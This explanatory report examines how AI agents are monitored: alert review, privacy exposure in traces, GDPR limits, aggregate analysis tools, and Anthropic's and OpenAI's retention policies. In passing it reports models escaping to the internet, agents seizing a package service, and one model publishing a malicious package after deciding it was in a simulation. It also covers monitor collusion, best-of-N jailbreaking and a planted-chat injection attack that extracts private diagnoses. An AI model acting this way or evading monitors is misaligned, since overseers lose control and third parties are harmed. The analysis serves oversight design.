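Reviewers may have to read disturbing material, because a monitor that looks for dangerous or abusive requests is designed to pass on the worst ones. Better filtering increases the proportion of such material in what they read. In the example, the second monitor raises the share of alerts that are real from 0.9 to 30 percent, so a reviewer who reads 29 alerts in five hours sees about nine real cases. Without that monitor, 29 alerts would usually contain one at most. The higher share makes the job more interesting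 if the harm is a deleted database, but worse if it is child abuse or a plan to kill someone. Social media moderators do similar work, and some have sued over its effect on their mental health.

Reviewers also have the burden of seeing private material. An office agent may have read its user's email about an illness or a divorce before it triggered the alert. When a company monitors its own employees' agents, the reviewer may know the user and have to keep working with them after accidentally learning something private. The reviewer may also have to decide whether to report something unrelated to the agent.

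It costs little to have the review software blur images and hide personal passages until the reviewer asks for them, or to give alerts about one team to reviewers from another. Shorter shifts cost more because they require more reviewers. If reviewers read for four hours a day instead of six, the 168 hours of alerts in the first example require 42 people instead of 28. Employers also need to let reviewers refuse certain kinds of case without harming their careers, which is difficult in a team of two or three.

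### Can AI do the reviewing?

For large searches, companies have no realistic alternative to using AI models as reviewers. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during its evaluations, its training or other work. A first scan for simple signs, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At 10 minutes per transcript, reading them would have taken one person more than 1.5 million hours, or about 850 years of full-time work. Claude read them instead. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others.

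AI screening also reduced the amount people had to review after Anthropic discovered that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 screened 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and further exclusions left 62, which a person could read in about 10 hours. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

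Excluding a company's own teams removes many deliberate tests, but it also removes any real misuse by team members or by someone who has stolen a member's login. A company that excludes them should at least check that the person behind each excluded transcript had a test to run.

An AI reviewer, however capable, can't find harm in transcripts it isn't given. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, in July, found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

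Finding four known incidents again does not prove that the later search was thorough. A search with a 50 percent chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search, so it might be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of break-in.

AI reviewers can share the mistakes of the agents they review. One Anthropic monitor, for example, flagged far fewer attacks when it read the models' reasoning. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar describes how the model Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package. A tired person might accept that argument too. Network logs of a connection to a real server would show a human or AI reviewer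 that the environment was real.

OpenAI's March system used one of the company's most capable models to check agents built on similar models. If such a model were working against its developer, it might not report misbehavior by similar models. A researcher at OpenAI acknowledged this concern and said that the company checks each transcript several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models may be less likely to collude, but they may miss what a more capable agent is doing. The transcript might also contain text meant to manipulate the monitor, such as an instruction to rate the session as harmless.

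People therefore still have to check the AI reviewers, but reading a random sample of the alerts they discard works poorly. In the example, the second monitor discards about 980 alerts a day, of which about one every two days is real. If a person reads a random 30 of the discarded alerts each day, which takes five hours, they will find a real one about every 73 days. At that rate, it would take years to learn whether the monitor's recall is 95 percent or 80 percent.

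A company can get an answer much sooner by planting transcripts of invented attacks at the start of the process and counting how many the monitors flag, how many remain after the later filters and how many the human reviewers recognize. If 80 of 100 planted attacks reach a reviewer and are recognized, the process probably catches between 71 and 87 percent of attacks of that kind. The same test measures alert fatigue, as long as the reviewers can't tell which cases are planted.

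OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with invented attacks. As of early 2026, Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged these attacks, but not how often the attacks passed its later filters and reached human review. If a monitor flags 95 percent of attacks and the next filter discards half of those, fewer than half of the attacks reach a reviewer. The results also depend on how closely the invented attacks resemble real ones, and the tests need new attacks as the agents change.

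## What does the record reveal, and about whom?

An agent's trace contains whatever the agent read while it worked, and other people wrote much of that. The trace can therefore contain information about customers, correspondents and colleagues who have never heard of the agent.

### What one short request exposes

Suppose Dana, who works for an electricity company, tells her office agent: "Reply to Mr. Keller about his late payments and offer him a call this week." A full-text trace of this task might contain the following.

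| Step | What enters the trace | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dana makes her request | The 15 words she typed | Dana and Mr. Keller |
| The agent searches her mailbox for "Keller" | Twelve emails, including one to Dana and his daughter in which Mr. Keller mentions his chemotherapy | Mr. Keller and his daughter |
| It looks him up in the customer database | The addresses, birth dates and unpaid bills of three customers named Keller | Mr. Keller and two strangers |
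| It opens Dana's calendar | A physiotherapy appointment, a union meeting and a colleague's disciplinary hearing | Dana and her colleague |
| It opens the rules on late payment | How long the company waits before it cuts off a customer | The employer |
| It drafts a reply | The email, and reasoning that Mr. Keller is seriously ill and probably can't pay this year | Mr. Keller |

In a chat without tools, Dana would have decided what to tell the model and could have left out the illness. An agent fetches the material itself and has to read it to find what is relevant. If the twelve emails average 150 words, the search alone adds 1,800 words to the trace, 120 times as many as Dana typed.

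The last row also contains the model's inference that Mr. Keller couldn't pay this year. Nobody had written that, and it may be wrong, but a company that records the chain of thought would keep this guess about his finances.

An agent that works from screenshots can pick up even more by accident, such as a private message in a corner of the screen. Coding agents read less mail, but *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents' transcripts contain source code and file paths, and that the prompts may include passwords or confidential business information. A coding agent investigating a billing error may also print rows from the customer database.

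The trace reveals more about Mr. Keller's health than about Dana's. Dana can look up her provider's privacy settings and change some of them, but Mr. Keller has no account with the provider and so has no settings to change.

### When a person may read it

Programs do most of the screening at AI providers, but people can read some conversations too. For ChatGPT and its other consumer services, OpenAI says authorized staff and contractors may read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access.

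Anthropic has the opposite default for consumer accounts, including those used with Claude Code. Its employees cannot access conversations unless the user agrees to share one as feedback or designated safety staff need it to enforce the usage rules. Users can also let Anthropic train on their chats and coding sessions. If they do, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates the data from the user's ID before anyone reviews it and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive parts. Removing the ID from a trace like Dana's would hide whose account it came from, but Mr. Keller's name would still be in the emails unless the tools filtered or obscured it.

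People may read a user's chats even if the user has opted out of training. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that Microsoft doesn't let Copilot users opt out of human review completely, because it needs some review to investigate suspected violations. Google disconnects Gemini chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. People may still review some chats for safety after a user turns off activity history.

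Business customers can get stricter terms. Under zero data retention, OpenAI's staff cannot review customers' content, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI may keep and have a person check. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs, which it excludes from human review unless the law requires it.

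When Anthropic retains business customers' data to look for larger patterns of misuse, it lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the data, for example after an automatic flag. The reviewers can't alter or suppress the log of their access. The log discourages snooping, but Mr. Keller doesn't learn from it that a stranger has read about his chemotherapy.

False alarms also reduce privacy, because a flag can lead a person to read the conversation. In the earlier example with a million sessions a day, a second automatic check whose errors are independent of the first's would keep strangers from reading about 980 harmless sessions a day.

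Dana's employer may have its own copy of the trace. The provider's rules don't cover who can open that copy, so her manager could read it.

### Records that also measure the worker

Hou and colleagues want companies to record structured data about every request a coding agent makes, including its cost, its result and whether it was a retry. They describe a senior engineer who gets a working fix accepted after two or three requests, and a junior engineer who averages nine requests and three abandoned attempts on the same kind of bug. A coach could use this record to see where the junior engineer needs help, but a manager could also use it to decide whom to fire.

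A company can rank developers by turn counts, retry rates and cost per developer, without the text of anyone's prompts. The prototype that Hou and colleagues built runs on the developer's machine and sends no prompt content to an outside collector. In a 93-day trial, it still recorded 6,775 requests in 51 sessions, with a total cost of $552 and an average of 107 turns per session.

Such a ranking can easily be wrong. A gateway, the program through which some of the agents' requests passed, recorded only 91 of the 6,775 because the others ran under subscriptions, which bypass it. A manager who relied on the gateway would think that developers with subscriptions hardly used agents. Developers with harder tasks may also need more retries, and the number of retries doesn't show how hard the task was.

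Hou and colleagues propose these safeguards as the default:

- Developers opt in to collection and can withdraw later.
- Every reported figure covers a minimum number of people, so that it can't be traced to one of them.
- Developers see the feedback meant for them, while managers see only totals for groups.
- The company limits how long it keeps raw transcripts.
- It may not use the data to rank individuals.

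These rules suit a system for improving productivity, though the trial didn't test whether they work. They suit security monitoring less well, because an employee who misuses an agent would not opt in, and a minimum group size would hide a single session in which an agent deletes a database. A company that wants to monitor both productivity and security needs two sets of rules. Security staff could examine all sessions for specific harms, while the productivity data stayed voluntary and aggregated. If both systems use the same stored data, the separation depends on who has access to it.

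Replacing developers' names with codes adds little protection inside the company. The proposed record identifies each developer by a hash, a code calculated from a name or email address. Unless the calculation uses a secret key, a manager with a list of 200 employees can quickly compute all 200 codes and match them to those in the record.

### What European law asks of the employer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Mr. Keller as well as Dana. An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, and consent is usually a poor one because employees who depend on their jobs can't freely refuse. So the opt-in above is a useful safeguard but a weak legal basis. Employers often rely on their legitimate interests instead. They must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people it affects must not outweigh the employer's.

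The employer must also tell employees what it collects and why. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for them, the employer must assess that risk before the monitoring starts. The GDPR has stricter rules for certain kinds of data, including health and union membership, and Dana's short trace contains both. National law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say when a company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

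The European Court of Human Rights considered similar questions in 2017, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A company had read an employee's messages to his brother and fiancée on a work messaging account, and dismissed him for private use of the account. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They had not properly examined whether he knew beforehand how far the monitoring went, what reason the company had for reading the messages themselves, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

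An employer that records everything its agents read should expect the same questions. Dana could hardly tell from a general "we log AI use" notice that the log includes her physiotherapy appointment.

### Is "it might help one day" a good enough reason?

Monitoring is necessary, in the legal sense, only if no less intrusive measure would achieve the purpose about as well. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation applies the same idea to each kind of personal data, which must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's stated purpose. The data must be adequate because a record too thin to reveal any harm invades people's privacy without any benefit.

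Almost any data might one day help to detect some harm, so that possibility alone can't justify collecting a particular item. If it could, it would also justify recording Dana's phone calls. The company has to say which harm it is looking for, how the item would help to find it and what it would miss without the item. For Dana's agent, the answers differ from one harm to another.

| Harm | What the monitor needs | What it can do without |
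|---|---|---|
| The agent sends customer data to a stranger | The recipient's address and the number of customer records in the message | Dana's calendar and the rest of her mailbox |
| An instruction hidden in an email takes over the agent | The text of the emails, at the moment of screening | The full customer records |
| The agent wrongly changes or deletes a customer's record | The tool call and its arguments | The text of the emails |

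The monitor can do without the calendar data. Detecting the second harm does require a program to read private emails, but the company doesn't have to store them all. It could keep the text only when the monitor flags something.

Microsoft advises firms to identify their main abuse and security scenarios and make sure they have the telemetry to detect each one. The same exercise can show firms which data they don't need for any of those scenarios.

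The best argument for keeping more data is that companies can't foresee every harm. With a minimal record, Anthropic might never have found its models' break-ins. But it found them in transcripts of model tests, which normally contain little about private individuals. A company can justify keeping full records of such tests much more easily than those of an agent that reads employees' mail. It could also keep full records from a few high-risk office agents, such as those that can transfer money, and much less from the others.

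### Leaving content out by default

The easiest way to protect the text of a session is not to record it. By default, OpenTelemetry would leave Dana's request and the emails out of her trace. The trace could still include a conversation number and the agent's name and description, and even these can be revealing. If the company named an agent "Debt counselor", anyone with access to the log could guess what its users talk about.

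Without the text, a monitor can detect that an agent has suddenly started making 50 times as many requests, but it can't distinguish a polite reply to Mr. Keller from a threatening one. The opt-in message field holds the chat history the model received, which for an agent includes what its tools returned. A company that turns this field on to see what employees ask for will also collect what the agent fetched, unless it filters the messages.

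There seems to be no published test of how much an outsider could learn about users from the default fields alone.

### Removing personal details before storage

Redaction means removing sensitive details from text before storing it. Some details aren't needed for monitoring. For example, a monitor that looks for leaked passwords needs a record that an agent sent a password, but not the password itself, so software can replace the password with a marker.

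Other redactions destroy evidence. If software replaces every email address with the word "address", a reviewer can no longer tell whether the agent wrote to Mr. Keller or to a stranger. Replacing each address with its own code preserves that distinction, but the log is still personal data under the GDPR as long as the company can turn the codes back into addresses.

Fixed rules can find passwords and card numbers because these follow patterns, but a sentence about an illness doesn't. Companies can ask an AI model to leave out personal details, with mixed results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested four small models on 100 invented medical chats, asking them to summarize what each user wanted and leave out any personally identifying information. The table shows how often personal details still appeared in the summaries.

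| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 8B | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |

The table shows that a company can't assume a summary is free of health data just because it asked the model to leave out personal information. It doesn't show how often a name like Mr. Keller's would stay in a summary. A disease without a name doesn't necessarily identify anyone, so a model may have kept it while following its instructions. Newer or larger models may also do better.

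Redaction before storage also comes too late to keep anything from the model's provider, which has already received the original text.

### Looking only at groups

Analysts can also study sessions without reading any of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this with a tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. An AI model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. The tool groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. The analyst sees only descriptions and numbers. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

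Clio can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. It found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of those conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts and removed them for coordinated abuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case. If one agent deleted one database, the case would go unnoticed in a large group such as "database maintenance", or Clio would discard it because its group was too small.

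When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work such as catching abusers, it weakens users' privacy protection by switching off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. The results can then be linked to individual accounts, and Anthropic limits access to a few authorized staff.

Hiding the conversations also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied usage through the tool. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and these errors were hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations.

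Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final descriptions Clio produced from 5,000 conversations. For the 2026 pilot, privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the descriptions Anthropic was about to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified nobody, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project.

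Annamalai and colleagues tested a more aggressive attack on a local copy of Clio. They assumed an attacker who knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 chats that mention the known facts and contain a hidden instruction to reveal the disease. If Clio groups the patient's chat with them, the group reaches 50 and its description can reveal the disease. Otherwise Clio discards the planted chats.

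In a test with Claude models and 1,000 other chats, a cautious version of the attack guessed the disease of 17 out of 100 invented patients, and all 17 guesses were correct. With 100,000 chats, it succeeded for only 2 out of 100, even though the attacker knew five symptoms in that test. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately and found unreliable.

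They object that the Imperial College audit didn't consider planted chats. Anthropic replies that such an attack is possible but impractical, partly because it samples randomly from a very large number of conversations and announces the sampling period only afterwards. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of the 100 million conversations in that period, or one in 400. The attacker would have to plant 19,600 chats to expect 49 in the sample. The patient's own chat would have only a 0.25 percent chance of being sampled, and if the attack then works 2 percent of the time, the overall chance of success is about 1 in 20,000.

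Sampling wouldn't protect Dana if her employer used such a tool on all of its employees' sessions. A company might have only 1,000 of them, and a colleague could easily know her age and gender. The employer could block this attack by requiring a minimum number of different employees in each group, because planting 49 chats is much easier for a colleague than opening 49 staff accounts.

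## How long should the records be kept?

A company that deletes its agents' traces quickly holds less private information at any one time, but may later lack evidence it needs. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and required business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. OpenAI continued to promise eligible customers that it would keep nothing. By November, both companies were introducing systems that let customers hold the records while the AI company's software searches them.

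### What old records make possible

Some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95 percent. To detect the repetition, a monitor must be able to compare requests. If it examines each request separately and then discards it, it finds only a single refusal, which is not unusual.

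Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A thief who uses a company's access key sends requests from a legitimate account, and those requests may look unusual only when compared with the account's normal activity.

Slower attacks require records to be kept longer. Someone who automates best-of-N jailbreaking might finish within an hour, so one day's records would be enough to catch it. But if an intruder takes one step every ten days, a 30-day store never holds more than four of those steps, and a monitor that needs five to recognize the attack will miss it.

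The monitor doesn't always need the full text, though. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it keeps some information. That could be as little as a count of refused requests for each account, which could reveal best-of-N jailbreaking without containing anything about Mr. Keller's chemotherapy. But someone has to decide in advance what to count, whereas the full text can also be searched for patterns nobody had thought of.

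Old records also let a company investigate harm it discovers late. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic noticed it 72 days later, on September 28. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the trace on August 17, 42 days before it noticed the tip. The police could still have shown Anthropic the tip, but Anthropic could not have looked up what the model had read and been told before sending it.

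This is only an illustration, because the agent was Anthropic's own, and a limit on how long a company keeps customer data doesn't necessarily apply to its internal logs. But a customer's agent could do the same thing, and its owner might take just as long to notice.

A 30-day limit can also delete the beginning of an incident and keep the end. When OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 30 days of records would have reached back only to June 20. They would have included the agents' takeover of the package service on June 26 and the break-in itself, but not the May 12 note that grew into the agents' message board or their first access to the internet on May 26.

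To reconstruct an incident from its first step, a company has to keep records for longer than the time between that step and when somebody stops the automatic deletion. Suppose records are deleted after 30 days, and a monitor flags a session on day 27 but nobody reviews the alert until day 31. The reviewer will find no records unless the flag exempted the session from deletion.

Keeping records for only a short time also makes it hard to tell that the period is too short. A company that deletes everything after 30 days can search its records only for incidents from the past 30 days. The longest time it can find that an incident went unnoticed is therefore 30 days, and it may conclude that 30 days is enough. Anthropic found a break-in from January when it searched its records in August. Under a 30-day limit, those records would already have been deleted.

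### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It applies to "covered models", which Anthropic considers substantially more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on November 9, according to its *Covered Models*. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

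According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode the zero data retention agreements that business customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with other Claude models.

Anthropic's main reason was that it needed to link requests. Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, it named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which criminals steal data and demand money not to publish it. Anthropic added in its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous months, including thefts of business customers' credentials and agents that behaved destructively on their own.

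These reasons support keeping records for some time, but they don't explain why it should be 30 days. Thirty days looks like a compromise between espionage campaigns, which can last much longer than a month, and bursts of reworded prompts, which are over quickly. A company with different threats could reasonably choose a different number.

In a passage of its risk report quoted by Business Today, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The prediction gives the stated reasons some credibility, since a company seldom chooses to displease its best customers. But to show that the rule works, Anthropic would have to report how many attacks it caught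 only because it had kept the data.

Anthropic promised to delete the stored conversations automatically after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content, safety investigations and legal duties. It also limits and logs its reviewers' access to them. Customers who qualify can add their own encryption keys. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

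Some customers worried about AI companies holding their data at all, not only about training. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that "we won't train on your data" and "we don't have your data" are different promises. A law firm that has promised clients not to show their files to anyone breaks that promise by giving a copy to an AI company, whatever the company does with it.

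### Who objected, and who defended the logs

Several large companies restricted their use of Anthropic's models. According to Global Security Mag, the software company Palantir pressed Anthropic for irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's latest model through its software. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work that involves proprietary software.

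In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that Microsoft also restricted internal use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles.

Palantir's word "irrevocable" matters because Anthropic had just shown that it could withdraw zero retention from a new model. A customer that builds a product on one model and plans to move to its successor can't rely on a promise that covers only the first. Nvidia could easily refuse because it has its own models, but a small law firm would have had to use an older model or another provider.

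Regulated businesses told Anthropic that if a new company holds their data, they have to tell all of their own customers, change contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and those rules exclude Anthropic's reviewers, however careful they are.

Some security practitioners thought the reaction was excessive. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that it reminded him of the outcry when companies first moved their data to Microsoft's and Google's servers. People got used to storing data there. He considers logging a basic part of security and notes that companies already keep logs of their databases and email. Anyone with data too sensitive for 30 days of storage can run an openly available model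 on their own machines, as his firm does.

Strand's comparison supports keeping logs but doesn't settle who should keep them. A company that logs its own email decides who can search the log and when to delete it. Nvidia could accept his whole argument for logging and still object to a supplier keeping a log of its chip designs.

Steven Swift of Suzu Labs argued that AI companies basically can't build adequate safeguards against new kinds of abuse without keeping logs for a time. He expected all new models to come with the same requirement, and thought Anthropic would probably extend the 30-day requirement to older models too. By late November it hadn't done so.

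On the other side, Donald McFarlane of Xcape compared the arrangement to a bailment, a legal relationship in which someone looks after another person's property, must protect it, and may use it only for the agreed purpose. He is especially concerned about large collections of data, because thousands of mundane interactions can together reveal something very sensitive about a person or company. Anthropic wants to keep conversations because linking requests can reveal an attack, but linking them can also reveal that a company is preparing a merger.

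Claudionor Coelho of Ridge Security raised the possibility that an AI company could also use metadata to learn which industries are worth entering. He presented no evidence that this has happened, but a promise not to train models on the data wouldn't rule it out, because it requires no training.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it needs some context over time to detect risks. The system is meant to obtain that context without letting OpenAI's staff see the content of requests.

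Suppose a thief steals a shipping company's access key. On Monday, the thief asks the model what software a port's customs website uses. On Tuesday, the thief asks about known flaws in that software, on Wednesday for a program that sends it malformed data, and on Thursday how to hide such traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes attacks like this, in which each request looks like ordinary research. Based on OpenAI's description, the system would handle this case as follows.

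1. The shipping company's own infrastructure holds the prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI answers each request and keeps no copy. In a second version, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form. The customer controls the keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.
2. OpenAI's existing safety systems check each request by itself. They may find nothing wrong with any of the four.
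3. The new software examines related requests together. It looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as routine research. It can also look for an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
4. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category of the activity and its severity. The shipping company receives the full alert.
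5. OpenAI uses this limited signal to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The shipping company looks up the four requests in its own records. Here it would discover the theft and replace the key. If the requests had come from a security tester it had hired, it could appeal by explaining this to OpenAI, and could choose to send the relevant text as proof.

OpenAI's exception for images of suspected child abuse still applies. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

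"Zero retention" in this scheme refers to what OpenAI can read. The conversations are still kept for a time, because software can't compare a new request with earlier ones that nobody saved. As Gogia describes the two companies' original plans, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the AI company to hold the alert. In his view, zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

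False alarms become harder to handle when staff see only a category and a severity. Staff who can read the flagged conversation can often dismiss a mistake before the customer notices. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false alarms. Suppose OpenAI receives 100 signals, of which 30 concern real misuse. Suspending every account would interrupt 70 legitimate customers, while waiting for each customer to explain would let the 30 real cases continue in the meantime. A wrongly suspended customer may also have to hand over the text it wanted to keep private to regain access.

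Sending the details to the customer works well if the attacker is an outsider with a stolen key, or if the customer's own agent has gone wrong, because the customer then wants to stop the harm as much as OpenAI does. But if the customer is the attacker, they learn from the full alert what the software detected. Vetting customers before they get zero data retention reduces this risk. It helps less when customers build products for the public, because a suspicious request may come from one of a million users whom neither company has vetted.

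### Anthropic's change of course

On September 1, less than three months after introducing its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and an early version was due on November 23. The 30-day rule remains, so headlines saying Anthropic had dropped it were only partly right. The change is that a business customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys.

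The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which performs what Metz calls occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert, but no access to the data behind it. This arrangement is very close to the one OpenAI described in August.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. At the storage price assumed earlier, a company with 10,000 agent sessions a week would pay about $1 a month for 30 days of full text, or about $100 if the system stored every complete request, plus fees for reading and moving the data. The larger expense is staff for the alert queue, which the customer now has to provide, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs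 stay in your cloud* points out.

Until the system is ready for everyone, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with no data retention for their internal business applications. It still checks these customers' individual requests, but it can't compare their conversations across days. Anthropic has temporarily given up, for some of its largest customers, a measure it had called essential. It may consider these companies unlikely to attack anyone, and that is probably right, but the stolen credentials it cited in September belonged to business customers, and a thief would want a large bank's key. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse, so it isn't the irrevocable guarantee that Palantir asked for.

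### What remains unexplained

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. It had promised a technical paper that month, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Customers therefore have to rely mostly on short descriptions of both systems.

The paper would need to explain how software can search data that its maker can't see. A program has to decrypt the text to scan it, so "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it", as the DeepLearning.AI article puts it. Whoever controls that program could, in principle, change it to send out more than a category and a severity.

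One possible answer is confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program and its data so that even the operator of the machine can't read them. It usually comes with remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. A customer can check this statement before releasing its decryption key, but someone still has to inspect the program to know what it sends out. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that such techniques can improve both privacy and safety.

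OpenAI is testing this technology for the model itself. On November 25, it announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing inside isolated hardware, and outsiders can verify its security. Under ordinary zero data retention, OpenAI promises to delete data it has been able to read, whereas Private Inference would prevent it from reading the data at all.

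It is also unclear how either monitoring system would detect missing records. A customer that controls the storage and the keys could delete an incriminating conversation before the next scan. A deletion log that the customer can't alter would help, and would reveal little about what the conversations contained.

### Current retention periods

The table shows how long several services keep business customers' data. The figures for Google come from Business Standard, the two-year limit for flagged content from the DeepLearning.AI article, and the rest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Metz.

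| Service | What someone keeps | Period | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, standard terms | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers of their clouds |
| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Fable models under the temporary exception | Nothing after processing | None | Nobody, unless the customer keeps a copy |
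| Content that Anthropic flags | The flagged content | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Nothing after processing, except images flagged as possible child abuse | None for other content | Nobody, unless the customer keeps a copy |
| Google's Gemini models, cache | Recently processed data, in memory | 24 hours; customers can switch it off | Google |
| Gemini with Google Search | Some search queries derived from the prompt | Up to 3 days | Google |
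| Gemini with Google Maps | Prompts, context and outputs | 30 days | Google |

OpenAI also lets qualifying organizations set their own retention period for some products, as OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* explains.

The Google rows show why agents complicate a promise of zero retention. Even if a company has arranged for the model's provider to keep nothing, Google keeps the prompt and its context for 30 days when the company's agent looks up a client's address on Google Maps. An agent that uses ten outside services may leave data with all ten, each with its own retention rules, so the company has to check every tool its agents can call to know how long its data will be kept.

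Agent data, including screenshots, may be kept longer than ordinary chats from the same company. TechCrunch reported in early 2025 that OpenAI could keep deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, an early browser agent, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has since retired Operator, so the 90-day figure may not apply to its current agents.

### The legal minimum and the legal limit

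European law requires companies to keep some records but forbids them to keep personal data too long. The EU AI Act sets the minimum period. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people recognize risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

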